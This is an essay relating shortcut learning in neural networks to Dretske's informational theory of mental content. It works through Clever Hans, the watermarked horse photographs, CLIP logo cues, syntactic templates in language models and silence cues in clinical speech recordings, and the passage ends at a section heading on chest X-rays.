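# Shortcut learning as a test of whether trained networks carry lawful information

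## What lawful information is and what a shortcut is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program gives good answers on a collection of examples. Shortcut learning is a common flaw in which the trained network does well on the usual test by following a rule that fails when conditions change. For example, a network might identify pictures of horses by a watermark on them, and then fail on horse pictures without one.

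The flaw bears on the older philosophical question of how a state inside an animal or a machine can be about something outside it. According to informational theories of content, the state carries information about the thing, and it must also depend on the thing lawfully, so that the dependence would hold even in cases that never occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent history of such views to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and to Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which took its basic notion from the mathematical theory of communication. A network that finds horses by watermarks looks like a poor candidate for carrying lawful information about horses, because its states may track an accidental feature of the photographs.

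Content may depend on more than information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes information, which concerns what causes a state, from use, which concerns what the state causes, and reports a widespread belief that neither alone gives a complete theory. So a state that carried no information about horses might still have some claim to be about them because of how it is used. But shortcuts first cast doubt on whether the state carries that information.

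### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition at the centre of his book. A signal r carries the information that s is F when two things hold:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is an object or situation at the source, F is a condition it may be in, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given the reading, the probability of petrol in the tank is 1. The second line excludes anything that was already certain before the signal came. Dretske explains k with a chess player who learns that a knight is not on a certain square. If he already knows that the knight could be on only one other square, he now has the information that it is there. A listener without that knowledge learns only that the knight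 is not on the first square.

Information is always true on this definition. When a network labels a zebra "horse", its state does not carry the information that a horse is present. This holds on any view of shortcuts, so the hard cases are those where the network answers correctly. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. For example, any signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

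Dretske sets the probability threshold for carrying information at 1, rather than .9 or .99, because a lower threshold would cause problems for combining information and passing it along. Suppose the threshold were .9, and a signal made it .91 probable that s is F and .91 probable that s is G. The probability of both together could fall below .9 (if the two are independent, it is about .83). The signal would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is F and G, which Dretske finds unacceptable. A lower threshold would also conflict with his xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, much as a perfect copy of a perfect copy preserves the original text. With a probability of .91 at each step, the probability of A given C could fall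 below .9, so C would not carry the information that A even though each step met the threshold.

He also wants to keep information tied to knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The probability that the ball is red is .94, but nobody would say they know it is red. If information is what people need in order to know, a probability of .94 is too low, and any higher threshold short of 1 looks just as arbitrary.

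Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book in the same journal, rejected the demand for a probability of 1. He says it is a standard fact about probability that a conjunction is less probable than its parts, and that people do grow more sceptical of a conclusion the more separate pieces of evidence it needs. He also says that information decays as it passes from hand to hand, as anyone would expect in the real world. No particle counter is 100% efficient, yet it would be absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. Suppes seems to be right about conjunction and copying, since anything that comes in degrees behaves this way. The bag of balls is harder to dismiss, but it counts only for someone who already takes information to be sufficient for knowledge, and Suppes also uses the word "information" for partial evidence. Scarantino, in *Information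 as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls the difficulty the stringency problem and offers a weaker theory on which a signal informs by changing probabilities.

Read literally, the definition implies that a network state accompanied by a horse only 95 times in 100 does not carry the information that a horse is present, even if the network responds to mane, hooves and outline. That objection concerns imperfect reliability. The worry about shortcuts is separate, and would remain even if the watermark and horses had always occurred together.

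### Why the dependence must be lawful

Two telephones usually ring independently of each other. Dretske imagines that, purely by coincidence, A dials B's number whenever C dials D's, so D's telephone rings every time A makes his call. Despite this perfect match, Dretske denies that the ringing of D's telephone carries the information that A is dialling, because a coincidence does not change the conditional probability that A is dialling given that D's telephone is ringing.

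The probability in the definition therefore cannot be the share of actual cases in which two things went together, which in this story is 1. In *Epistemology and Information*, a later chapter, Dretske says his book assumed, without argument, an objective reading of probability, such as a propensity or a frequency in the limit. He also gives an example in which a message is true but carries no information. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, Herman is chosen, and a messenger takes a note with his name to their employer. With eight equally likely outcomes, the draw generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and over a reliable channel the note delivers all 3. Suppose instead that the messenger loses the note, forgets the name, and writes down one of the eight names at random, which happens to be "Herman". The employer reads the same word and forms the same true belief. But given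 that word, the probability that Herman was chosen is still 1/8, the same as for each of his colleagues, so the note delivers 0 bits. A network's correct answers could likewise carry information or just happen to be right.

*Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses a related case from the book, in which all of Herman's children have measles by coincidence. The question is whether Alice's being his child carries the information that she has measles. The probability that she has measles should be conditioned only on her being Herman's child, since including her measles in the condition trivially makes the probability 1. It is easy to make the same mistake with a finished dataset, where every picture already has a label.

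Dretske uses a counterfactual test to recognise a lawful dependence. In his example, the thermometer in his room reads 72°F, his room is at 72°F, and the reader's room happens to be at 72°F too. The thermometer carries information about his room because, where it hangs, it would not read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature. It carries no information about the reader's room, because it would still read 72°F if that room were warmer or colder. Dretske treats this counterfactual support as a symptom of an underlying law, though later philosophers have built a theory of information on the counterfactual alone.

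His example of the spheres is the closest to the problem of shortcuts. Suppose that all the spheres in some domain are plastic purely by accident. A state in someone's brain may then depend on an object's being spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic. Such a state carries the information that the object is a sphere but not that it is plastic, even though every sphere in the domain is plastic.

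The "law" in lawful information can be understood strictly or loosely. Scarantino distinguishes the 1981 book's probabilistic definition from a stricter one in the same book, which requires a law of nature or logic to guarantee that s is F whenever the signal occurs. Hardly any everyday signal meets the stricter definition if laws must hold everywhere and refer to no particular individuals. By 1988 Dretske required only "some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation". Only this looser version is usable for networks, because they learn from particular collections of data, such as photo archives, and no law of nature refers to those. On this version, a dependence is nomic if a law or some other stable ground explains it, and a correlation is accidental if nothing explains it beyond the particular cases in which someone found it.

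### Channel conditions

Communication theory needs a framework of stable conditions within which to measure how other things vary together. Dretske calls these the channel conditions and sets the probability of a change in them at 0. In an instrument whose pointer moves along a scale, for example, the spring could weaken or break, the resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If every such possibility counted, even a good instrument would seem to fall short of probability 1. Every channel would be noisy and the theory would have no application, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if the molecules in it counted as contents.

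The conditions have to actually hold, but nobody has to know that they do. In the later chapter he gives the example of an instrument with new batteries. New batteries always have some small chance of being defective, but if these ones work, that chance does not count against the readings.

Dretske concedes that the choice of channel conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. But it cannot be wholly free, or any signal could be said to carry any information. Scarantino illustrates the problem with Dretske's example of a doorbell. We can perhaps take it for granted that the wires are intact, but children press the button and run away often enough that a ring doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door. For a network, the obvious channel conditions are that the weights have not changed since training and that the camera works.

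### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but stops working when the test conditions get harder. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a network implements. Some rules do not fit the training examples. Others overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both the training examples and these new ones.

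A shortcut passes a test in which researchers split a collection of data at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then follow the same probability distribution, and the test data are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with regard to the training data. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, and only such a test exposes a shortcut.

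Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, so it had learned to use location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the original pictures equally well, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An i.i.d. test can't distinguish these three rules because they all give the right answers on pictures with the original arrangement.

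The definition depends on a purpose, because someone has to say what solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is subjective. It also doesn't specify why the misleading property went with the right answer, so a shortcut need not rest on an accidental correlation. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them misses a cow on a beach, but cows do graze on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were in fact using the smell of the paint, which was not linked to the colours by coincidence either.

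Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified definition of a shortcut and list three in use: a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input. They propose comparing two features using pairs of inputs. For example, a network might be trained to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, where each digit is red or green, and rely entirely on colour.

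- For pairs that differ in colour and belong to the same digit class, the network's answers never agree (0) and the true labels always do (1). The difference is −1.
- For pairs that share a colour and belong to different digit classes, the answers always agree (1) and the labels never do (0). The difference is +1.

The shortcut bias is half the difference between these two numbers, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the largest possible value. A network that relied only on the digit would score 0 on both kinds of pair and have a bias of 0. The calculation needs inputs in which colour and digit disagree, so the bias is undefined for a collection in which they always agree.

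Training seems to arrive at shortcuts partly because they have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the correct one on the whole training domain and has a shorter description. In one example, the task is to recognise balanced strings, and the training set contains two of them. A list of those two can be shorter than the general rule, so a learner biased toward short rules may settle on the list, which rejects every longer balanced string.

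### Target, cue and internal state

Machine-learning researchers also speak of information, by which they mean statistical dependence under a given distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the answer during training that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information once the system is in use. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, requires that the instructed task and an irrelevant visual cue have positive mutual information in the training distribution. A coincidence can count as information in this sense if the distribution contains it, but Dretske would not count it. *Use and usability* (2026) is closer to Dretske. On the least demanding concept of representation it describes, activity inside a neural network represents whatever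 it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious.

The *target* is the condition in the world that a network's state is supposed to indicate, such as the presence of a horse. The *cue* is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a watermark, a background or a texture. The *internal state* is an activation (the number that a unit takes on for a given input) or a pattern of activations, including the network's output. One link runs from target to cue and another from cue to state.

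After training, the weights no longer change, and they determine what state would follow from any input, including pictures that nobody has taken. The link from cue to state therefore supports counterfactuals, as the thermometer's link to its own room does. Without the watermark, the state would have been different. Such a network is deterministic, in that the same input always produces the same state. But the inputs vary, so we can still ask how probable a cue or a target is among the inputs that produce a given state.

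The weights determine which state an input produces, but Dretske's definition concerns what can be inferred about the input from the state. If another pattern, such as a printed caption, produces the same state as the watermark, the state carries only the information that one or the other is present. So even for the cue, we need experiments to find out what a state carries information about.

The link from target to cue lies outside the network, either in the world or in how someone assembled the dataset. It may depend on the optics of fur, the habits of cows or one photographer's routine, or it may be a coincidence in the data. Training adjusts the weights the same way in all these cases.

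Dretske's ideas combine easily with those of Geirhos and colleagues, though he was not writing about shortcuts and they define shortcuts without a theory of content. By the xerox principle, a state that carries information about a cue also carries whatever information the cue carries about the target. If the cue accompanies the target only by coincidence, the state carries nomic information about the cue but none about the target. The plastic spheres case has the same structure, with the round shape as the cue and the plastic as the target. The inference assumes that the state depends on the target through this cue alone. A network that responded to the watermark and also, more weakly, to the outline of the horse would have to be judged separately.

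The inference also doesn't cover every shortcut, because a rule that fails under new conditions may have had a lawful basis under the old ones. A thermometer moved from the living room to the garden stops carrying information about the living room, but it did carry that information before. The stars and moons example shows that it can be hard to tell whether a shortcut had a lawful basis. The training pictures were made by a rule that put the stars in two of the corners. If we hold that rule fixed, as we hold a voltmeter's spring fixed, only a star could have appeared at the top right, so the network's state carries the information that the picture shows a star. If we allow for other ways of arranging the pictures, the state doesn't carry that information. Dretske's theory permits either conclusion until we specify which conditions are stable enough to take for granted, and that requires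 knowing why the cue accompanied the target.

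## Finding which cue a network responds to

To explain why a cue accompanies a target, we first have to know what the cue is. A test score doesn't identify it, as the example of the stars and moons showed. Psychologists studying animals met this problem long before machine-learning researchers, who still call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to read, do sums, keep track of dates and recognise musical notes. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think, while other people suggested that the horse picked up sounds, smells or thought waves. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that showed how Hans produced his answers.

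Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, he showed Hans cards that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
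| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

He alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or mood could not explain the horse's failures. Hans evidently needed something from the questioner.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out whether he needed to see the questioner. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. A test with smaller blinders went wrong because Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had managed it. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as if sight didn't matter.

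Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked upward a little, and Hans stopped. The movements were involuntary and so small that most onlookers missed them. Pfungst found that questioners could turn their backs on Hans and still get right answers, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, describes the cue as facial expressions.

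Pfungst confirmed the cue by producing it deliberately. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, didn't move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results. Hans would also start tapping without a question when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

The cue was broader than a head movement. Hans also stopped when the questioner raised an arm or a placard, though not for sideways movements. Raised eyebrows seemed to work too, but Pfungst couldn't tell whether his head had moved slightly at the same time. Researchers who edit images have the same difficulty, because changing one property often changes another.

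### Setting two cues against each other

Dretske proposes a similar test for what a child has learned. Suppose a child learns the word "water" from samples of water. Every sample contains oxygen, because nothing can be water without it. So any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Why not say, then, that the child has learned to recognise oxygen?

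Dretske suggests testing the child on things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust or air. A child who had learned to respond to oxygen would call them "water", and a normal child doesn't. On his view, what someone responds to depends on which properties of the signal cause the response. In his example, a friend announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You can tell from the pattern who is at the door. The same knocks may frighten away a fly, but any knocks about as loud would have done that, so the fly isn't responding to the information that your friend has arrived.

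Rust and air work here as a cue-conflict test. In all the samples the child learned from, water and oxygen are either both present or both absent, but rust contains oxygen without water. The two can be separated only in this direction, because by law anything that contains water also contains oxygen. With Hans, Pfungst could separate the head movement from the right answer in both directions, by moving his head at the wrong count or keeping it still at the right one.

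The test can't rule out a candidate that would produce the same responses as "water". Neither rust nor air is a clear liquid, so testing with them can't distinguish a child who has learned "water" from one who has learned "clear liquid", though testing with a glass of gin could. Dretske allows for this when he says the child has learned water "or some approximation thereto".

The general procedure is as follows:

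1. List the properties that accompany the right answer in the ordinary data, any of which could explain the network's success.
2. Make or find inputs in which two of these properties disagree, and keep everything else as similar as possible.
3. Record which property the response follows. Include inputs where both are present and inputs where both are absent, to check that the response still behaves normally.
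4. Repeat the test with other rivals, since the winning property may only stand in for a narrower or broader one.

Researchers have applied this design to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and to pictures of animals in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. But they have to list the possible cues first, and the list may leave out the one the network uses. For example, Hans's admirers and critics had considered heat from the questioner's body but overlooked the questioner's nod.

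### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unsuspected cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that computes statistics over many small patches of the image and passes them to a simple linear classifier. Both had learned to detect horses and 19 other kinds of thing. They did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a program ranks the pictures with a horse above the rest.

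To see what the programs relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a program's output among the pixels of the input. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance R back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. For example, a unit with a relevance of 8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the output, and colouring each pixel by its share gives a relevance map.

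On one horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright notice naming the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a notice because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to test the cue that the map had suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier detected a horse, which it had not done before the tag was added. Across the four pictures, its answer depended on the tag, not the animal. Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the neural network's answer.

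So the presence of a cue in the data doesn't determine whether a given program will respond to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network benefited from earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. The Fisher vector classifier also computes separate statistics for fixed areas of the picture, so it can easily use a mark that always sits in the same corner.

Only a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, so it can't account for all of the classifier's score. To find the other cues, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the relevance maps by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. Some maps highlighted a horse and rider, some highlighted the tag in upright or wide pictures, and some highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The same classifier can therefore use different cues for different pictures in one category.

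The same grouping revealed a cue that people had missed when looking through the neural network's maps. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the strips above and below each wide photograph by copying the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually gave a plain blue band. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips in other ways, random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" the most, and plain sky blue lowered it the least. In photographs without an aeroplane, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself. The maps had shown that the borders mattered, but these experiments were needed to show that the network responded to their lack of detail and sky-like colour.

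Editing photographs is safer than sorting existing ones for finding the cue. Both programs detected horses better in photographs with hurdles, but they may have been responding to the hurdles or to the horse's pose. A horse at a hurdle often faces the camera in mid-jump, so it is tall and narrow in the picture. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Painting out the hurdles would be a more direct test, because it would leave the horse's pose unchanged.

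### Models trained without labels

Many programs now build on a large model trained without labels for the task at hand. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier learns to answer from that. Any shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with an extension of relevance propagation. The method divides the similarity between two images' representations among pairs of regions, one from each image.

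PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients similarly largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier that used the model's representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged across the positive and negative classes. In the test set, it correctly classified all 45 negative X-rays from a large American archive but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative ones from the smaller collection that had also supplied the positive cases. Reliance on text would explain this difference, but the two sets of X-rays also differ in other ways, so the error rates alone don't show that text was the cause.

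Kauffmann and colleagues tested the cue more directly by editing pictures of trucks. The representations of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, relied on a logo in the corner of some photographs of garbage trucks. When they pasted the logo onto every picture, so that it no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the relevance maps had highlighted the truck itself, and accuracy barely moved (74.8% to 74.5% for SimCLR, and 80.2% both times for Barlow Twins). The maps and the edits are both more credible because they agree. Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%.

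They found that a program for detecting defects in factory products responded to a cue with no particular location. The program, which is not a neural network, compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of flawless products and reports a defect if the difference is large. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both missed defects and false alarms. The ordinary relevance maps looked reassuring because most of the relevance lay on the actual defects, but some was scattered over the background for no obvious reason.

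Kauffmann and colleagues therefore described each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and divided the relevance among the patterns as well as the pixels. The unexplained part came mostly from the finest patterns. To test this, they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with software that smooths away fine detail. The new software produced better images, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. When they blurred the images slightly before inspection, the score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new. An ordinary map couldn't have revealed this cue, because it shows how much each place in the image matters, and fine detail was everywhere.

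### Syntax and meaning in language models

In language, a cue can be a property of the whole sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models answer from a sentence's syntactic pattern instead of its meaning. They define a pattern, or template, as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun.

They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements of fact drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The models had to supply the final name. Shaib and colleagues then varied the words and the template separately. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the right name in the following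 shares of cases:

| Version of the sentence | Template from training | Template of another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different syntax | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the template from training, accuracy was as high with antonyms as with synonyms, so the model's output seems to have depended little on whether the sentence affirmed or denied the connection. Switching to another template cut accuracy by more than half, although the vague sentences meant much the same. Both results suggest that the template was a cue.

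The other two rows complicate this. Random words with the right parts of speech mostly failed, so the template isn't enough by itself. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but that isn't typical of the models trained in this experiment. The largest model often answered correctly when given a paraphrase, though the smallest scored only 0.53. The models appear to respond to a mixture of template, fluency and perhaps particular words. Shaib and colleagues have shown that syntax strongly influences the answers, but not that it is the only cue the models use.

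Their tests of models as released are harder to interpret. They asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to judge whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. They counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. When synonyms replaced words in the template, accuracy was 0.85 for familiar templates and 0.48 for unfamiliar ones. But sorting templates this way makes a gap likely whatever the cause, because a template that led to a wrong answer will often do so again after a few words change. Accuracy with familiar templates also fell to 0.46 for antonyms and 0.15 for random words. By the paper's own criteria, these drops look more like reliance on particular words than on syntax.

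GPT-4o showed a similar gap with synonyms, 0.69 versus 0.36. Shaib and colleagues call this result speculative because they can't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the same data. The first experiment is better evidence because in it they chose which template went with which kind of fact.

### What each method can establish

Relevance maps are most useful at the start, when nobody knows what to look for. A map attributes the output for one input to parts of that input, but doesn't by itself show how the output would change if the input did. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that such methods can miss sensitivity to an object's size or position or to the colours of the whole image, and can't highlight the absence of a feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to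 find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps, struggled when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the usual correlation.

Bender and colleagues look for cues by having an image generator alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A person or another program then judges whether the alteration changed the intended feature. For example, they trained a classifier to recognise blond hair using a collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men. When the generator altered a picture of a blond woman until the classifier answered "not blond", the result was sometimes a picture of a blond man. This showed that the classifier was using the person's sex, and nobody had to suspect it beforehand. The method can find only cues that the generator can change.

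Deleting a cue shows whether the network needed it for its answer on that input. If the answer stays the same, the cue may still have an influence, because another cue may be enough without it. For example, a network that could recognise a horse by either its outline or the tag would still recognise the horse in any clear photograph after the tag was deleted. The horse study provides further evidence about its neural network, which found horses about equally well in test photographs with and without the tag. Deletion also has to remove the cue completely, which the small blinders did not do, without disturbing anything else that matters.

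Putting a cue into a new input shows that it can produce the answer for that input. The sports car stood on grass, a common setting for horses, so we can't infer that the tag would have had the same effect on a car in a garage. A conflict test shows which of two cues the network follows when they point to different answers. The other cue may still affect the answer when nothing conflicts with it. Researchers can also probe the network's internal states for a property, but finding it there doesn't show that the output depends on it.

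Deletion, swapping and conflict all test whether the state would have been different if the cue had been different. The researcher runs the network with the same weights on an input with the cue and on a matching input without it. If the state changes, and the edit altered nothing else important, the state depended on the cue in that case. Repeating the test on many varied inputs supports a general claim about inputs of that kind, and the dependence is lawful because the weights are fixed.

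None of this shows that the state depends lawfully on the target. The Fisher vector classifier would label the tagged car "horse" whether the tags were on horse photographs by coincidence or because a picture library specialising in horses put its name on everything it published.

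## Explaining why the cue accompanies the target

To find out why tags and horses appeared together, we have to look at the world and at the people who collected the data.

### Dretske's persistence condition

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer required a law of nature, only some condition that explains why the correlation persists. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990), a commentary on the book, discusses how this applies to the doorbell. A ring indicates a visitor in Dretske's neighbourhood, but not in one where animals regularly press the buttons. The laws of nature are the same in both places, so the difference comes from local circumstances. Dretske says many of the signs animals use to find food have only this "local validity" and are reliable only in the animal's natural habitat or somewhere like it.

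The condition concerns why a correlation continues, even if it began by chance. A photographer might happen to use a date-printing camera the first time she photographs horses, then keep using it for horses out of habit. The habit then explains why dates and horses continue to appear together. Explaining the cue and the target separately isn't enough. In Dretske's story of the telephones, each caller presumably had a reason to dial, but nothing coordinated the two calls. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea later proposed their own conditions on the reason for a correlation.

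For a trained network, there are four main reasons why a cue might accompany a target, and they can occur together:

- Chance agreement: the cue and the target coincide in the cases collected, and nothing would keep them together in further cases.
- An artefact of collection: the way people gathered, recorded or labelled the data brought the cue and the target together.
- A local regularity: the cue and the target go together in some part of the world, whether or not anyone collects data there.
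- An effect of the target: the target itself produces the cue.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws a similar but coarser distinction between world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset, as when waterbirds appear over water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data were obtained, as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature.

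### Chance agreement

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give an example of chance agreement in which air pollution seems to follow the phase of the moon in one sample, but the correlation disappears in a new one. Nothing made the two vary together, so the correlation fails Dretske's condition. Only chance agreement is accidental in this strict sense. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses "accidental" more loosely, for any sampling-induced correlation that nobody put into the data on purpose. The tag on the horse photographs was accidental in the looser sense, even though the practice of one online picture collection explains the correlation.

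A cue that matches the target only by chance seldom becomes a shortcut when the dataset is large. A network that relied on such a coincidence in its training examples would be overfitting, and the usual test on held-out data would detect this because nothing would make the coincidence recur. So if a cue still predicts the target on a large held-out set, something is probably sustaining the correlation, at least within that source of data.

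The exception is a dataset with many examples from only a few people or places. If fifteen speakers supply hundreds of recordings, a chance correlation between the cue and the target among the speakers will recur throughout the recordings.

### Silence in clinical recordings

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) studied five collections of recordings that researchers use to develop speech tests for illness. They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second of each, and on only the parts where a speech-detection program found no speech. They also repeated each test after filtering out background noise. The scores below are F1 scores weighted by group size, for classifiers that used features from wav2vec 2.0, a general speech model.

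| Collection and task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO: dysarthria, 15 speakers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ: depression, 275 speakers | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's disease, 37 speakers | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz: Parkinson's disease, 112 speakers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| UCLASS: place of recording, 128 speakers | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

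The results are less uniform than Jouaiti and Ma's summary suggests. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 speakers are not depressed, so a program that labeled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Scores for that collection range from 0.60 to 0.75 across all tests, so even the full recordings reveal little about depression. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording was made. The silence evidently contains signs of the location, but this doesn't show that location was correlated with any diagnosis. In Neurovoz, where everyone was recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment, scores were lower for silence than for speech.

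TORGO contains recordings of seven speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, and eight without it. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, since loudness seemed the obvious cue, but a classifier given only the silence still scored 0.92 with another set of features. They suspect that the cues come from recording conditions, but say they have not identified the source.

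Chance is a serious possibility with so few speakers. One of the feature sets they used has 6,373 acoustic measurements. Suppose that none of these had anything to do with dysarthria and that each had a fixed value for each speaker. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven speakers out of fifteen, so the probability that a given measurement puts all seven dysarthric speakers above the other eight, or all seven below, is

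2 / 6,435 ≈ 0.0003

and the expected number of measurements that do so is

6,373 × 2 / 6,435 ≈ 2.

About two measurements would therefore separate the groups perfectly by luck. Jouaiti and Ma rightly tested on speakers who were not in the training data, but a fifth of fifteen speakers is only three. A measurement that separated the training speakers by luck would have about a one in eight chance of classifying all three correctly.

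The silence could also reflect the illness itself, since dysarthria involves breathing as well as speech, and a microphone may pick up breaths between words. A coincidental link between silence and dysarthria would disappear with enough new speakers, and a recording artefact would disappear if we recorded people with and without dysarthria in the same way. A link due to audible differences in breathing would remain after both changes. So even when we know that a classifier is responding to silence, we can't yet say whether its state carries nomic information about dysarthria.

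### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

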